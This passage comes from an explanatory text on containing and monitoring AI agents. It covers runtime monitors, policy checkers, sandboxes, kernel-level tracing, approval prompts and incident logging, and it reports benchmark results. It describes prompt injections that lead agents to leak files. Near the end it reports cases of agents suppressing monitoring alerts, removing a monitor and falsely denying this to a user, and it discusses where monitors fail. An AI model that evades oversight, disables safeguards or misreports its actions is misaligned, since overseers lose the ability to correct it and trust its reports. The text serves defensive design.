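The rules allow mail to an outsider in the clean state but not in the exposed state. The monitor needs to remember only its current state, however long the run has been.

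A single automaton has to monitor the whole assistant. The code runner reads the tables and the mail sender sends the mail, so an automaton that monitored only one component would miss one of those actions. The automaton's state also has to be kept across restarts if the data is. If the assistant saves its statistics in the memory store, next week's run starts with private data already in the notes, so the automaton should start in the exposed state.

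This rule is cruder than the labels that travel with each piece of data, because a single read of private data blocks all later mail to outsiders, even mail with nothing private in it. A designer can sometimes avoid this by reordering the job's steps. If the assistant has read nothing private when it starts, it can mail the summaries to its two outside subscribers before it runs the statistics.

### What a monitor can and can't enforce

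Schneider also proved a limit. A monitor that sees only the run so far, and can only stop it, can enforce nothing but safety properties. A safety property is a rule that a run can break only at some definite point, after which nothing can repair the damage. In symbols, if a run σ breaks the rule P, then σ has a finite beginning τ such that

every run that begins with τ also breaks P.

The reason is that the monitor has to base a rejection solely on the beginning of a run, as *Science of Security Historical Perspective* explains. If the monitor stops a run that could still have continued in a way that obeyed the rule, it has stopped an acceptable run. If it waits instead, it will miss any run that breaks the rule without ever reaching a point where obeying it becomes impossible.

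Rules that use earlier actions to decide who may access what are safety properties, as Basin and colleagues (2012) note, so the rule in the diagram is enforceable. The rule "every new paper eventually appears in a digest" is not a safety property, and the monitor can't enforce it. However many weeks a paper has waited, it could still appear next week, so the monitor never has grounds to stop the assistant. Rules that compare several runs are not safety properties either.

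A deadline turns the rule about papers into a safety property. If a paper must appear in the digest within four weeks, the assistant breaks the rule at a definite moment when it misses that deadline. A monitor can detect the violation, but stopping the assistant then won't put the paper in the digest, and the monitor can't stop time from passing. Detecting violations is therefore not enough to enforce a rule with a deadline.

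A monitor that can also hold back actions, or insert its own, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose every change to the notes must eventually have an entry in a log. A monitor that can only stop the program can't enforce this, because the entry could still come later. A stronger monitor could hold each change back until the program writes the entry and then release both, or it could write the entry itself. Holding an action back works only if the program can continue without its result. The memory store can keep running while a change is held back, but the page-reading model can't summarise a paper until the monitor releases the download.

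### When the monitor isn't sure of the facts

The automaton requires a definite label for each file, private or not. Often the monitor has only a probability from a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to contain sensitive data. A cut-off, such as treating a file as private if the probability is at least 50%, is easy to apply but discards information. If a request draws on two messages with estimates of 45% and 25%, both fall below the cut-off, but the chance that at least one is sensitive could be as high as 70%.

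Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, keep the probabilities until the final decision. Their monitor handles each tool call in a cycle:

1. It intercepts the call and suspends it.
2. It evaluates the state that the system would be in afterwards, including which files would then contain sensitive data, and calculates an upper limit on the probability that this state breaks the policy.
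3. If the limit is below a chosen threshold, the tool runs and the monitor commits the new state to its records. Otherwise, it blocks the call, keeps the old state and tells the agent why.

In their example, an agent redacts one file, merges it with another and sends the result to an outside company. The first file has a 90% chance of being sensitive, the redaction tool fails 10% of the time, and the second file has a 20% chance of being sensitive. If these facts are independent, the probability of a leak is

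0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272

But they may not be independent. The tool might fail only on files that really are sensitive, and those failures might never coincide with a sensitive second file. In that worst case, the probability is

min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.3

With a threshold of 30%, the monitor blocks the message under the worst-case estimate and sends it under the estimate that assumes independence. The gap between the two estimates can be much larger. A redaction tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, but assuming independence means that running the tool twice on a file lowers the estimated failure rate from 10% to 1%.

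Computing the exact worst case requires checking every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. It may overestimate the risk but never underestimates it.

It was tested on 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 recorded agent runs, with thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%. It blocked every violation, and at least 98.3% of the actions it blocked were real violations. A method that assumed independence caught only 60–70% of violations in the shell commands. Decisions averaged about 0.2 seconds for the shell commands and 0.3 for the agent runs.

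The perfect detection rate was guaranteed, because the test counted an action as a violation when its exact worst-case probability crossed the threshold, and the method never underestimates that probability. The low false-alarm rate is more informative, but the researchers generated the classifiers' error ranges at random and left out tasks with more than 12 facts and rules, because they couldn't calculate the exact answer for those.

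The method assumes that an attacker can't make the classifier or the redaction tool fail more often than it did in testing. It also needs a description of how each tool passes on sensitive data, which nobody can write in advance for a script the agent has just written. Over a long run that merges many files, the upper limit can approach 100% even if every starting probability is small, and the monitor would then block everything. The estimates are also uncertain, since a redaction tool that passes 100 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

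### Policies that a model writes for each task

People can't write a separate policy for every request a user might make, and a single policy broad enough for all of them gives each task more rights than it needs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the policy from the user's request, before the agent reads anything else. The policy consists of rules about tools and the values they receive, such as "allow mail if the recipient is on the group's list". Ordinary software applies the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

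The policy may have to change as the agent works. If a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, nobody knows which tools it needs until it has opened the email. The model then proposes a new policy, but the email might contain an injection, so Progent checks what the change would do. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

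A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can be true together, searches for a call that breaks this condition. If it finds one, the change needs approval. An injection may persuade the model to allow mail to a stranger, but the solver will notice that the old policy refused such mail.

Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. The initial policy alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules the model wrote before it saw any untrusted text. About 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

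In the main tests, the approver accepted every request, to imitate a careless user. The attack figures therefore measure how well the model wrote and updated the rules, not how much the solver helps when someone considers its warnings. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results could cause Progent to relax its own restrictions. The solver stops this happening silently, but the user can still approve the wrong change.

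Progent assumes the user's request is harmless. It doesn't cover attacks on the text of the agent's answers, or attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, such as steering the agent toward one of several allowed products.

### Declared intentions and single-use grants

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the task's limits into the operating system's interface. Before an agent starts, it submits a manifest listing the files, sites, tools and outputs it needs, and the points where a person must confirm an action. The system then builds an interface with only those functions. If the manifest doesn't include network access, the agent has no function for opening a connection. An agent that may send messages calls a "send message" function and never handles the underlying connection.

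This makes the rules easier to read, since "send a message to this list" is closer to what the user wants than a rule about network ports. But the "intent" the system enforces is only what the manifest declares. Zhao and colleagues assume that manifests and approvals come from a trusted source, and that the hardware's isolation and a small kernel work correctly. They also acknowledge that an agent could combine permitted functions to do something nobody intended. The interface's designers have to prevent the functions from being combined to recreate the general access they replaced.

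Permission can also remain in force after the conditions that justified it have changed. A person might approve sending a digest to twelve subscribers, and the planning model might then add a thirteenth. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify a decision that applies to one exact action, including its final recipient, amount and other values. The decision records the declared intent, the policy version and the supporting evidence, and can lead to a single-use grant. It becomes invalid if the action changes. In a small test with bank transfers, 32 processes tried to use the same grant simultaneously, and exactly one succeeded in each of the 100 trials.

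Their company-written specification explicitly leaves it to others to establish that the declared intent is what the person meant, that the evidence is true, and that every action passes through the check.

### Requiring a proof before each action

A policy engine has to decide quickly, which limits how complicated its rules can be. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, give the hard part to the agent. The parties write down conditions that must always hold, and the agent has to attach a mathematical proof to each tool call showing that the call preserves them. A small program checks the proof and carries out the call only if the proof is correct. Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking one is much easier. (They call the system that does this the Airlock, but it isn't the Airlock of Abdollahi and colleagues.)

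In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract requires that

- spending ≤ €2,000, including fees
- recipients of the passport ⊆ {the consulate}
- the rating of every booked hotel ≥ 7 out of 10

The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. The agent asks for a rating, gets a 5, and asks again, trying for a higher one, but the system returns the recorded 5. The agent then books a hotel rated 8 for €900, which the checker accepts. Later, an injected message tells the agent to send the passport to another address. That call also fails, although nothing in the system detected the conflict of interest or the injection.

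The contract lets the agent divide the €2,000 as it likes, as long as it proves that each payment keeps the total within the budget. With an ordinary permission policy, someone would have to work out in advance which payments are safe in every situation.

The conditions are safety properties, so Schneider's result allows a monitor to enforce them. The agency also wants to be paid, and the family doesn't want to wait indefinitely. The system holds a €300 fee from the start, pays it when the agent proves that the trip and the visa are complete, and refunds it if 30 days pass first. The system inserts the refund action itself, which a monitor that could only stop the agent couldn't do.

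Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for any agent, including a malicious one. The proof assumes that the checker and the surrounding software work, that the agent is isolated, and that the descriptions of the tools are accurate. If the booking tool's description leaves out a fee, a correct proof could still lead to spending of more than €2,000. The contract also has to express what the parties want, and some of that, such as a hotel's quality, is hard to express in formal language. The parties therefore agree on a particular model and prompt to rate hotels and treat the ratings as true, so the checks would not catch a bad rating.

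A contract of this kind seems excessive for the literature assistant, whose rules are simple enough for a policy engine to check directly. Proofs make more sense when an agent has to choose among many acceptable plans and the parties don't trust each other.

### Asking a person

Most of these designs send some requests to a person. According to OpenAI, Codex can ask for approval before running any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask. InfoQ (2026) reports that before OpenAI built its Windows sandbox, Codex users on Windows had to approve nearly every action or give the agent full access.

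Users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most requests from a coding agent are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Judging whether approval works would require knowing how many harmful requests users refused. But users did pay less attention as the prompts accumulated, and Anthropic found that experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked.

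A sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts, because nobody has to approve an action that can't do much harm. Claude Code's sandbox cut prompts by 84%, so a user who had received 100 would receive about 16. Those 16 deserve more attention, because the sandbox couldn't settle them. NVIDIA recommends a new approval each time an agent's action would break an isolation rule, and considers a single approval that covers later requests inadequate. Codex lets users approve a type of action for a whole session, which reduces prompts but also approves requests that the user hasn't seen.

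A model can also answer some of the questions. Codex's automatic reviewer is a separate agent that receives the planned action and the recent context. It approves low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has clearly authorised them, and otherwise stops for review. Claude Code's automatic mode catches about 83% of overeager actions (those that go further than the user wanted) before they happen.

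That leaves 17%, or about one in six. If an agent attempted five such actions and the reviewer's mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would get through is

1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.61

As with the redaction tool, the reviewer's mistakes may not be independent. A reviewer that misses one action may miss similar ones every time and reliably catch other kinds. The figure also doesn't measure how well the reviewer would perform against an attacker trying to mislead it.

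### Fixed rules and models as judges

A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same request, however persuasive the text around it. People can read it and test it before the agent starts, though it can use only the distinctions its author thought of. A rule can keep the data tables out of an email, but it won't catch an unpublished result that the planning model has paraphrased. A model that judges each request might catch the result. It might also miss it or refuse harmless messages, and the text it judges may come from an attacker.

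The risk therefore depends on whether the model can only tighten the limits or also loosen them. If it can only refuse requests or narrow a policy, its worst mistakes are refusing a harmless request and allowing a harmful one that the fixed rules already permitted. If it can approve exceptions, a mistake can give the agent new rights. Progent lets its model narrow the policy freely and requires approval for anything wider, although an operator can make that approval automatic. Codex's reviewer can let an action run outside the sandbox. This saves the user time but makes the reviewer part of the trusted computing base, so a company that uses it should still block access to certain files and sites regardless of any approval.

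Fixed rules can decide almost everything the literature assistant does, including which sites it contacts, which tables it reads and which addresses receive the digest. A model could check the digest sent to the two outside subscribers for unpublished results. If the model flags any, a member of the group should review the message before it is sent. A member should also approve any change to the subscriber list. These requests should be rare, so the member is more likely to read each one before answering it.

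## Monitoring the components from outside

Rules can stop only the behaviour that somebody thought to forbid. If the literature assistant's page-reading model downloads the same paper 150 times in a week, it stays within its budget of 200 and breaks no rule, but something has gone wrong. A black-box monitor is meant to catch behaviour like this. It records what the components do, compares that with what they should do or usually do, and raises an alarm or blocks the action when the two differ.

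### What a monitor can observe

| Signal | Example from the assistant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System calls | The code runner opens a data table and writes a file in its scratch folder | What the new file means |
| Network traffic | A download program receives 2 megabytes from a publisher's site | The contents, unless a proxy decrypts them |
| Resource use | The code runner uses all its processor time for ten minutes | Whether this is a long calculation or a fault |
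| Messages between components | The planning model tells the mail sender to send the digest | Whether a web page influenced the instruction |
| Results | The digest, the notes and the replies from tools | How a component arrived at them |

On Linux, many monitors collect system calls with eBPF, a kernel feature that runs a small program whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process opening a file. The kernel first checks that the program will finish and use memory safely. Developers don't have to change the monitored component.

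The difficulty is the volume of events. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, traced AI agents working in containers. They recorded only 15 kinds of event, but an average session still produced about 3,500 events. Nobody can read that much, so a monitor needs a way to pick out the events that matter.

### Checking behaviour against a specification

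A designer can write down what a component may do and have the monitor look for departures. Policy engines already do this for requests with a clear meaning, such as a call to a mail tool. Scripts are harder, because it is often impossible to tell from a script's text which files it will read or which sites it will contact. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a monitor from Google DeepMind that finds out by running each command provisionally:

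1. Tether runs the command in a temporary layer on top of the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes stay in the layer.
2. Tether traces the command's system calls, and a proxy holds back its outgoing network requests.
3. It translates the calls into abstract actions, such as copying one file to another or uploading a file to a site. There are 11 kinds.
4. It updates a label on each file involved. A copy of a sensitive file becomes sensitive too.
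5. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies the company's inventory over it, and tries to upload it again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because by then the report has the inventory's label.

Tether can't determine exactly what a program did with the data it read. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data from the first file as having passed to the second. This causes some false alarms, but it avoids missing a real transfer.

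Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two benchmarks of recorded coding-agent runs, using a single policy and a list of each task's sensitive files. The first benchmark had 199 attacks and 218 harmless runs, and the second had 145 attacks and 1,372 harmless runs. Tether blocked every attack in scope, and wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs on the first benchmark and 5.0% on the second. The scope excluded attacks that broke no data-flow rule, and runs that used databases or background services that Tether couldn't trace in detail. The results are good evidence that the method stops the leaks a policy describes, but not that it stops attacks in general.

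A company can also use system calls to check the models it downloads, since a model's files can contain harmful programs. An attacker can disguise such a program inside a file, but the program still has to make system calls to open other files or contact a server. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a monitor that records a model's system calls as it runs. The monitor found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

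### Learning normal sequences of system calls

Specifications take effort to write, so researchers have long tried to learn normal behaviour from examples. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) modelled their method on the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. The method records which system calls follow which in normal runs, then counts the unfamiliar combinations in a new run.

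In their worked example, a normal run makes these eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

(The call "mmap" makes a file available as memory, and "getrlimit" looks up a resource limit.) Looking up to three calls ahead, the monitor learns the following:

| Call | Next call | Two calls later | Three calls later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
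| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | none |

A new run then has "open" as its fourth call instead of "mmap":

open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Four pairs in this run are missing from the table. "Open" comes directly after "open", and also three calls after it. "Open" comes two calls after "read", and "getrlimit" comes two calls after "open". For a run of *L* calls and a view of *k* calls ahead, the number of pairs to check is

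k × (L − (k + 1)/2) = 3 × (8 − 2) = 18

so the new run has a mismatch rate of 4/18, or 22%.

Forrest and colleagues mainly tested the method on sendmail, a program that delivers mail. They sent 112 varied messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs when they looked five calls ahead. Other common programs had mismatch rates of about 5–32% against sendmail's table, so the method could easily distinguish one program from another. Attacks were harder to detect. With a longer window, successful attacks on sendmail had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 5.3%, while a harmless mail-forwarding loop had a rate of 2.3%, so any threshold low enough to catch all the attacks would also have flagged the loop.

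The researchers built the table from artificial messages and didn't measure false alarms on a working mail server. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) later collected normal behaviour from live use as well.

The method assumes that a program's code stays the same, so its calls come in a fairly consistent order. This is true of the assistant's mail sender but not of the code runner, which every week runs programs that nobody has run before.

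*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly this affects established detectors. The attacks changed an agent's own memory, instructions or settings. The study compared 55 attack runs with 60 normal runs of coding, research, operations and general office tasks.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks detected | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
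| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of six system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| AIDE | Changes to files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Events that match fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual graphs of processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Decision tree | Unusual writes, judged by size, timing and related features | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

STIDE, which works much like the 1996 method, caught every attack because it flagged almost everything, including 26 of the 28 normal runs in which the agent left its memory, instructions and settings alone. The decision tree raised few false alarms, but it could judge only 23 of the 55 attacks and caught 15 of them. The percentages are rough because the normal runs repeated only 20 tasks, but no detector in the test combined broad coverage with few false alarms.

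Monitors that learn from a model's answers have a similar problem. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes one that looked for statistical changes in a model's output. It did well at first, but flagged 92% of harmless answers when the inputs became as varied as they would be in practice. Comparing each answer only with earlier answers to the same test question cut this rate to 30%, which is still too high for most uses.

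### Tracing data through processes and files

A harmful job can pass through several programs. For example, an agent might write a script that a scheduler runs hours later, when the agent has already stopped. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, follow such jobs with a graph that connects processes and files. The monitor marks the agent's process and spreads the mark by four rules:

1. When a marked process starts another process, the new one is marked too.
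2. When a marked process writes to a file, the monitor marks the file.
3. When any process reads a marked file, the monitor marks that process.
4. When a marked process ends, the monitor marks the process that started it.

The graph includes only successful operations, so a refused attempt to open a file does not appear in it. In the tests, Agent-Warden slowed programs by 0.2–3.5%. It also reconstructed a chain of events, linked by a file, that was missing from the agent's own log.

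A mark means that the agent may have influenced a process, but it doesn't prove that any data passed. The fourth rule in particular is deliberately cautious, and on a busy machine the marks could spread to many unrelated programs. Agent-Warden follows only processes and ordinary files, so it would lose track of data sent over a network.

Graphs are much better at showing who changed a file than at showing whether the change was an attack. Chen and colleagues matched 21 attack runs with 21 harmless runs of the same tasks. In all 42 runs, the graph showed which file had changed and that the agent had changed it. For 13 of the pairs, they could also check for a link from a file the agent had read to the file it changed. They found the link in 12 of the 13 attack runs and all 13 harmless runs.

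### The semantic gap

The kernel can record that the mail sender sent a file, but not why. This is an example of the semantic gap, the difference between what an agent is trying to do and what its low-level actions reveal.

Chen and colleagues put the consequence precisely. Let π(x) be everything a monitor can observe about an action x. If an attack *a* and a legitimate action *b* satisfy

π(a) = π(b)

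then the monitor has to flag both or neither. Better statistics can't help, because the monitor has nothing with which to tell them apart. It needs more information, such as the task the user set or whether the agent was expected to update its memory at that point.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes the gap to missing layers. On an ordinary computer, the kernel decides which folders a browser can write to, and the browser decides which cookies to send to which site. Each makes the decisions it has the information for. An agent turns a general instruction directly into shell commands and tool calls, with no layer in between where a rule about the instruction's meaning would naturally fit.

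Better logs can narrow the gap. OpenAI finds that ordinary security logs mainly show what happened, such as a new process or a changed file. Codex can also log the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network requests. When security software on an employee's computer raises an alarm about Codex, an AI triage agent reads these logs, and OpenAI's security team reviews its analysis to decide whether the event was expected, a harmless mistake or a real problem.

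### Having a model read the log

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, combine both kinds of record without changing the agent's software. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. An eBPF program attaches to the encryption library that the agent uses. It copies the messages between the agent and its model before encryption or after decryption, when they are readable.
2. Another eBPF program records the files, connections and new processes of the agent and of everything the agent starts.
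3. AgentSight links each reply from the model to the actions that followed. It checks whether the acting process descends from the agent, whether the action came within a short window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a file name, address or command from the reply reappears in a system call.
4. A second model reads the linked record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

AgentSight slowed Claude Code by 0.4% when compiling a project, 3.4% when exploring one and 4.9% when writing code, an average of 2.9%. The figures come from only three runs of each task with the monitor and three without. They include only the delay to the agent and exclude the price of running the second model.

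In one trial, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. In another trial, it detected an agent repeating the same failed web search. These are individual cases, though, and Zheng and colleagues give no false-alarm rate.

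King and colleagues later tested the combination more widely. They collected 4,047 sessions covering 17 kinds of threat, and trained detectors on system calls alone, on prompts and tool records alone, and on both. Using both generally worked best, because some kinds of attack could be identified only from system calls and others only from prompts and tool records. System calls were useful even though typical harmful and harmless sessions looked much alike, because the two differed mainly in extreme values, such as an unusually high number of some call. These detectors classify a session only after it has ended, so they can't stop an attack in progress.

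Having a model read every event is slow and expensive. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that makes most decisions using cheaper checks on where data came from, and consults a model for only 3.1% of decisions. On its own benchmark, the system scored 96.4% for keeping the agent useful and 96.8% for blocking attacks. It did worse on GitHub and shopping tasks, where legitimate actions often use values from untrusted pages, such as product listings. The literature assistant has the same difficulty, because almost everything in its digest comes from web pages.

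*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that the monitoring model's verdicts can vary with the choice of model and the wording of its prompt, and that collecting kernel events raises privacy concerns. Sistla and colleagues point out that prompt injection can mislead the monitoring model too.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company's agents make a million requests a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises

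- 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 real alarms
- 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

That makes about 1,010 alarms, of which about 10 are real, so the chance that any given alarm is real is just under 1% (9.9/1,009.9). People often expect a much higher figure because they overlook how rare harmful requests are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

| Harmless requests flagged | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
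|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

Reducing false alarms matters far more than catching every harmful request instead of 99%, which would add one real alarm every ten days. Axelsson (2000) reached the same conclusion for ordinary computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. In his example, a small installation produces a million log records a day, and two intrusions affect 10 records each. Even a detector that caught all 20 of those records would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

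Axelsson doubted that people would keep checking a less accurate monitor. Studies in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false. Nobody had yet done such studies in computer security, so he extrapolated his estimate for security staff from these plants.

Current detectors are often far from these rates. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen small prompt-injection detectors on the kind of tool results that agents receive. The share of harmless results they flagged ranged from none to over 90%. Published scores were a poor guide to how many attacks a detector would catch. The best detector on the BIPIA benchmark caught only 2% of the injections in AgentDojo when Liu set it to flag 1% of harmless results. A designer should therefore test a detector on results from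 the system's own tools.

False-alarm rates also depend on what the monitor counts. Tether's 2.3% is a share of whole runs. If the million requests belonged to 1,000 runs, and 10 of these contained an attack, a monitor with that rate would raise about 23 false alarms a day. If it caught all 10 attacks, about 30% of its alarms would be real. But each alarm would point to a run of 1,000 requests, which takes longer to investigate than a single request.

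A second check can filter out false alarms. If it kept 99% of the real alarms in the original example and only 1% of the false ones, about 10 of each would remain, so half the alarms would be real. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first.

Restricting each component also helps with monitoring, because its normal behaviour becomes easier to describe. The literature assistant's mail sender should start once a week, read one message, contact one server and stop. Almost any departure deserves attention. The code runner has no such routine, so tracing where the data goes makes more sense than looking for unfamiliar calls.

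### Reading the model's reasoning or activations

Monitoring from outside misses anything that leaves no trace in a component's behaviour. *Grading the Graders* includes attacks in which a model followed an injected instruction but its answer showed no sign of this. The monitor detected 60% of these attacks, whichever text features it used.

A monitor could also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, or their activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce its output.

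| Monitor reads | What it adds | What it costs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside behaviour | A record of what happened, whatever the model | Tracing, storage and staff to check alarms | Harm shows in actions the monitor can observe |
| Written reasoning | A stated purpose to compare with the actions, sometimes before they happen | More text to analyse, some of it private | The text reflects how the model reached its decision |
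| Activations | Possible signs of trouble that appear in neither the actions nor the text | Access to the running model, and a detector fitted to it | Researchers have understood correctly what the signs mean |

Mickens and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how the model reached an answer, and they consider current methods for interpreting a model's internals fragile. *Grading the Graders* leaves open whether activations would have revealed the attacks its monitor missed.

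Guillotine leaves the choice of misbehaviour detector to whoever runs it. Its hypervisor would give the detector everything that passes through the model's ports, along with the contents of the model's memory and registers. Filters on the model's input and output need only the port traffic. Other methods, such as interrupting a model when its activations enter a region associated with harmful output, need the internal data. The detector would be part of Guillotine's trusted computing base, so the hypervisor's careful design wouldn't make up for a poor detector.

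Most companies that use a model over the internet can't read its activations, and some providers show only a summary of its reasoning. These companies have to rely mainly on the model's outside behaviour for evidence. Where the reasoning is available, a monitor can more safely use it to raise alarms than to cancel them. If the planning model writes that it will email the data tables to a stranger, the monitor has good grounds to act before the request arrives. But if an email has already broken a rule, a harmless explanation in the reasoning shouldn't count for much.

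### What isolation hides

A strong boundary that contains an agent can also prevent outside software from monitoring it. Companies often install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to monitor processes and files for signs of an attack. When corporate security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't observe the agent. Anthropic explains that the software can detect only a hypervisor process on the host, and nothing inside the virtual machine.

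A company's security software can't stop an attack in progress inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic currently addresses this by letting administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. It advises other developers to expect questions about monitoring early.

The choice of sandbox affects which monitors will work. eBPF programs on the host can record an ordinary container's system calls, but they get much less detail from gVisor or a virtual machine, where a separate kernel handles most calls.

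One remedy is to put a sensor inside the boundary. King and colleagues ran a tracing program in each agent's container, which made it easy to tell which session an event belonged to. When they checked 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events was in the wrong log. But they assumed that the agent would not tamper with the sensor, and a sensor that shares the agent's environment is less trustworthy than one outside it.

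A broker outside the boundary can still record every request for a file, website or password, as long as the component has no other way to get them. It can't observe calculations or temporary files inside the sandbox. For the literature assistant's code runner, a designer could combine a sensor inside gVisor, for detail, with the broker's record of every table the code runner received and every result it returned. If the two differ on a request, the broker's record is the one to trust.

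## Keeping records and responding to an alarm

After an alarm, someone has to find out what happened and decide what to do. Both tasks depend on records that the component couldn't alter, delete or hide from the people who need them. Two cases at OpenAI in October 2026 show why this is hard.

On October 3, a researcher gave a task to an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol and told it not to post in Slack, the chat service OpenAI uses. The agent later treated this instruction as a reason to suppress monitoring alerts to OpenAI's security team. The monitor kept recording its findings, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), but no person received an alert. In a second case, on October 6, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor from a program it was migrating. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor,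 the agent falsely said no. OpenAI's systems did not automatically stop either run.

OpenAI thinks both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence. But OpenAI is also testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring, and it says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right. The answer matters little to a designer, because if an agent can switch off a monitor by misreading an instruction, it can also do so deliberately.

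In the first case only the record survived, so the operating layer has to protect the route that alerts take from the monitor to a person, as well as the log. Where the monitor runs matters most. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that Codex's monitoring is hard to disable because it runs in the service that handles the model's requests, outside the agent's reach. OpenAI has also instructed its automatic reviewer, a model that can make mistakes, to block attempts to disable monitoring.

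OpenAI had also seen several agents launch new software with monitoring turned off, though the agents themselves were still monitored. A safer layer would attach the monitor to everything a component starts, as Linux does with control groups, so that the component never has to set up monitoring itself.

### What to record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper mainly about what investigators need from developers, recommends keeping activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools an agent uses. A US government document of October 16, 2026, from the standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, recommends also keeping the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the environment it ran in, and the actions and tool calls that the controls rejected, according to a summary in The National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.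 The document's practices are voluntary and mainly concern the training and testing of very capable agents.

If the literature assistant's page-reading model tried 40 unlisted addresses before an alarm, the rejected requests may be the best evidence of what it was doing. Such requests are easy to overlook because they did no harm.

The log should include each model's replies, because running the job again may not produce them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop pointed out that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions.

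Organisations also have to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents they learn about late. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, gives two examples. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. An organisation that deleted its logs after a month would have had no record of either incident to examine. The article also recommends checking an agent's account of what it did against logs that the receiving systems write. For the assistant, these include the mail server's list of sent messages and the publisher's count of downloads.

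Keeping logs for a long time risks exposing the group's unpublished results, which a full log of the code runner's work would contain. The layer therefore has to restrict access to the log as carefully as to the data tables.

### Making changes to a log visible

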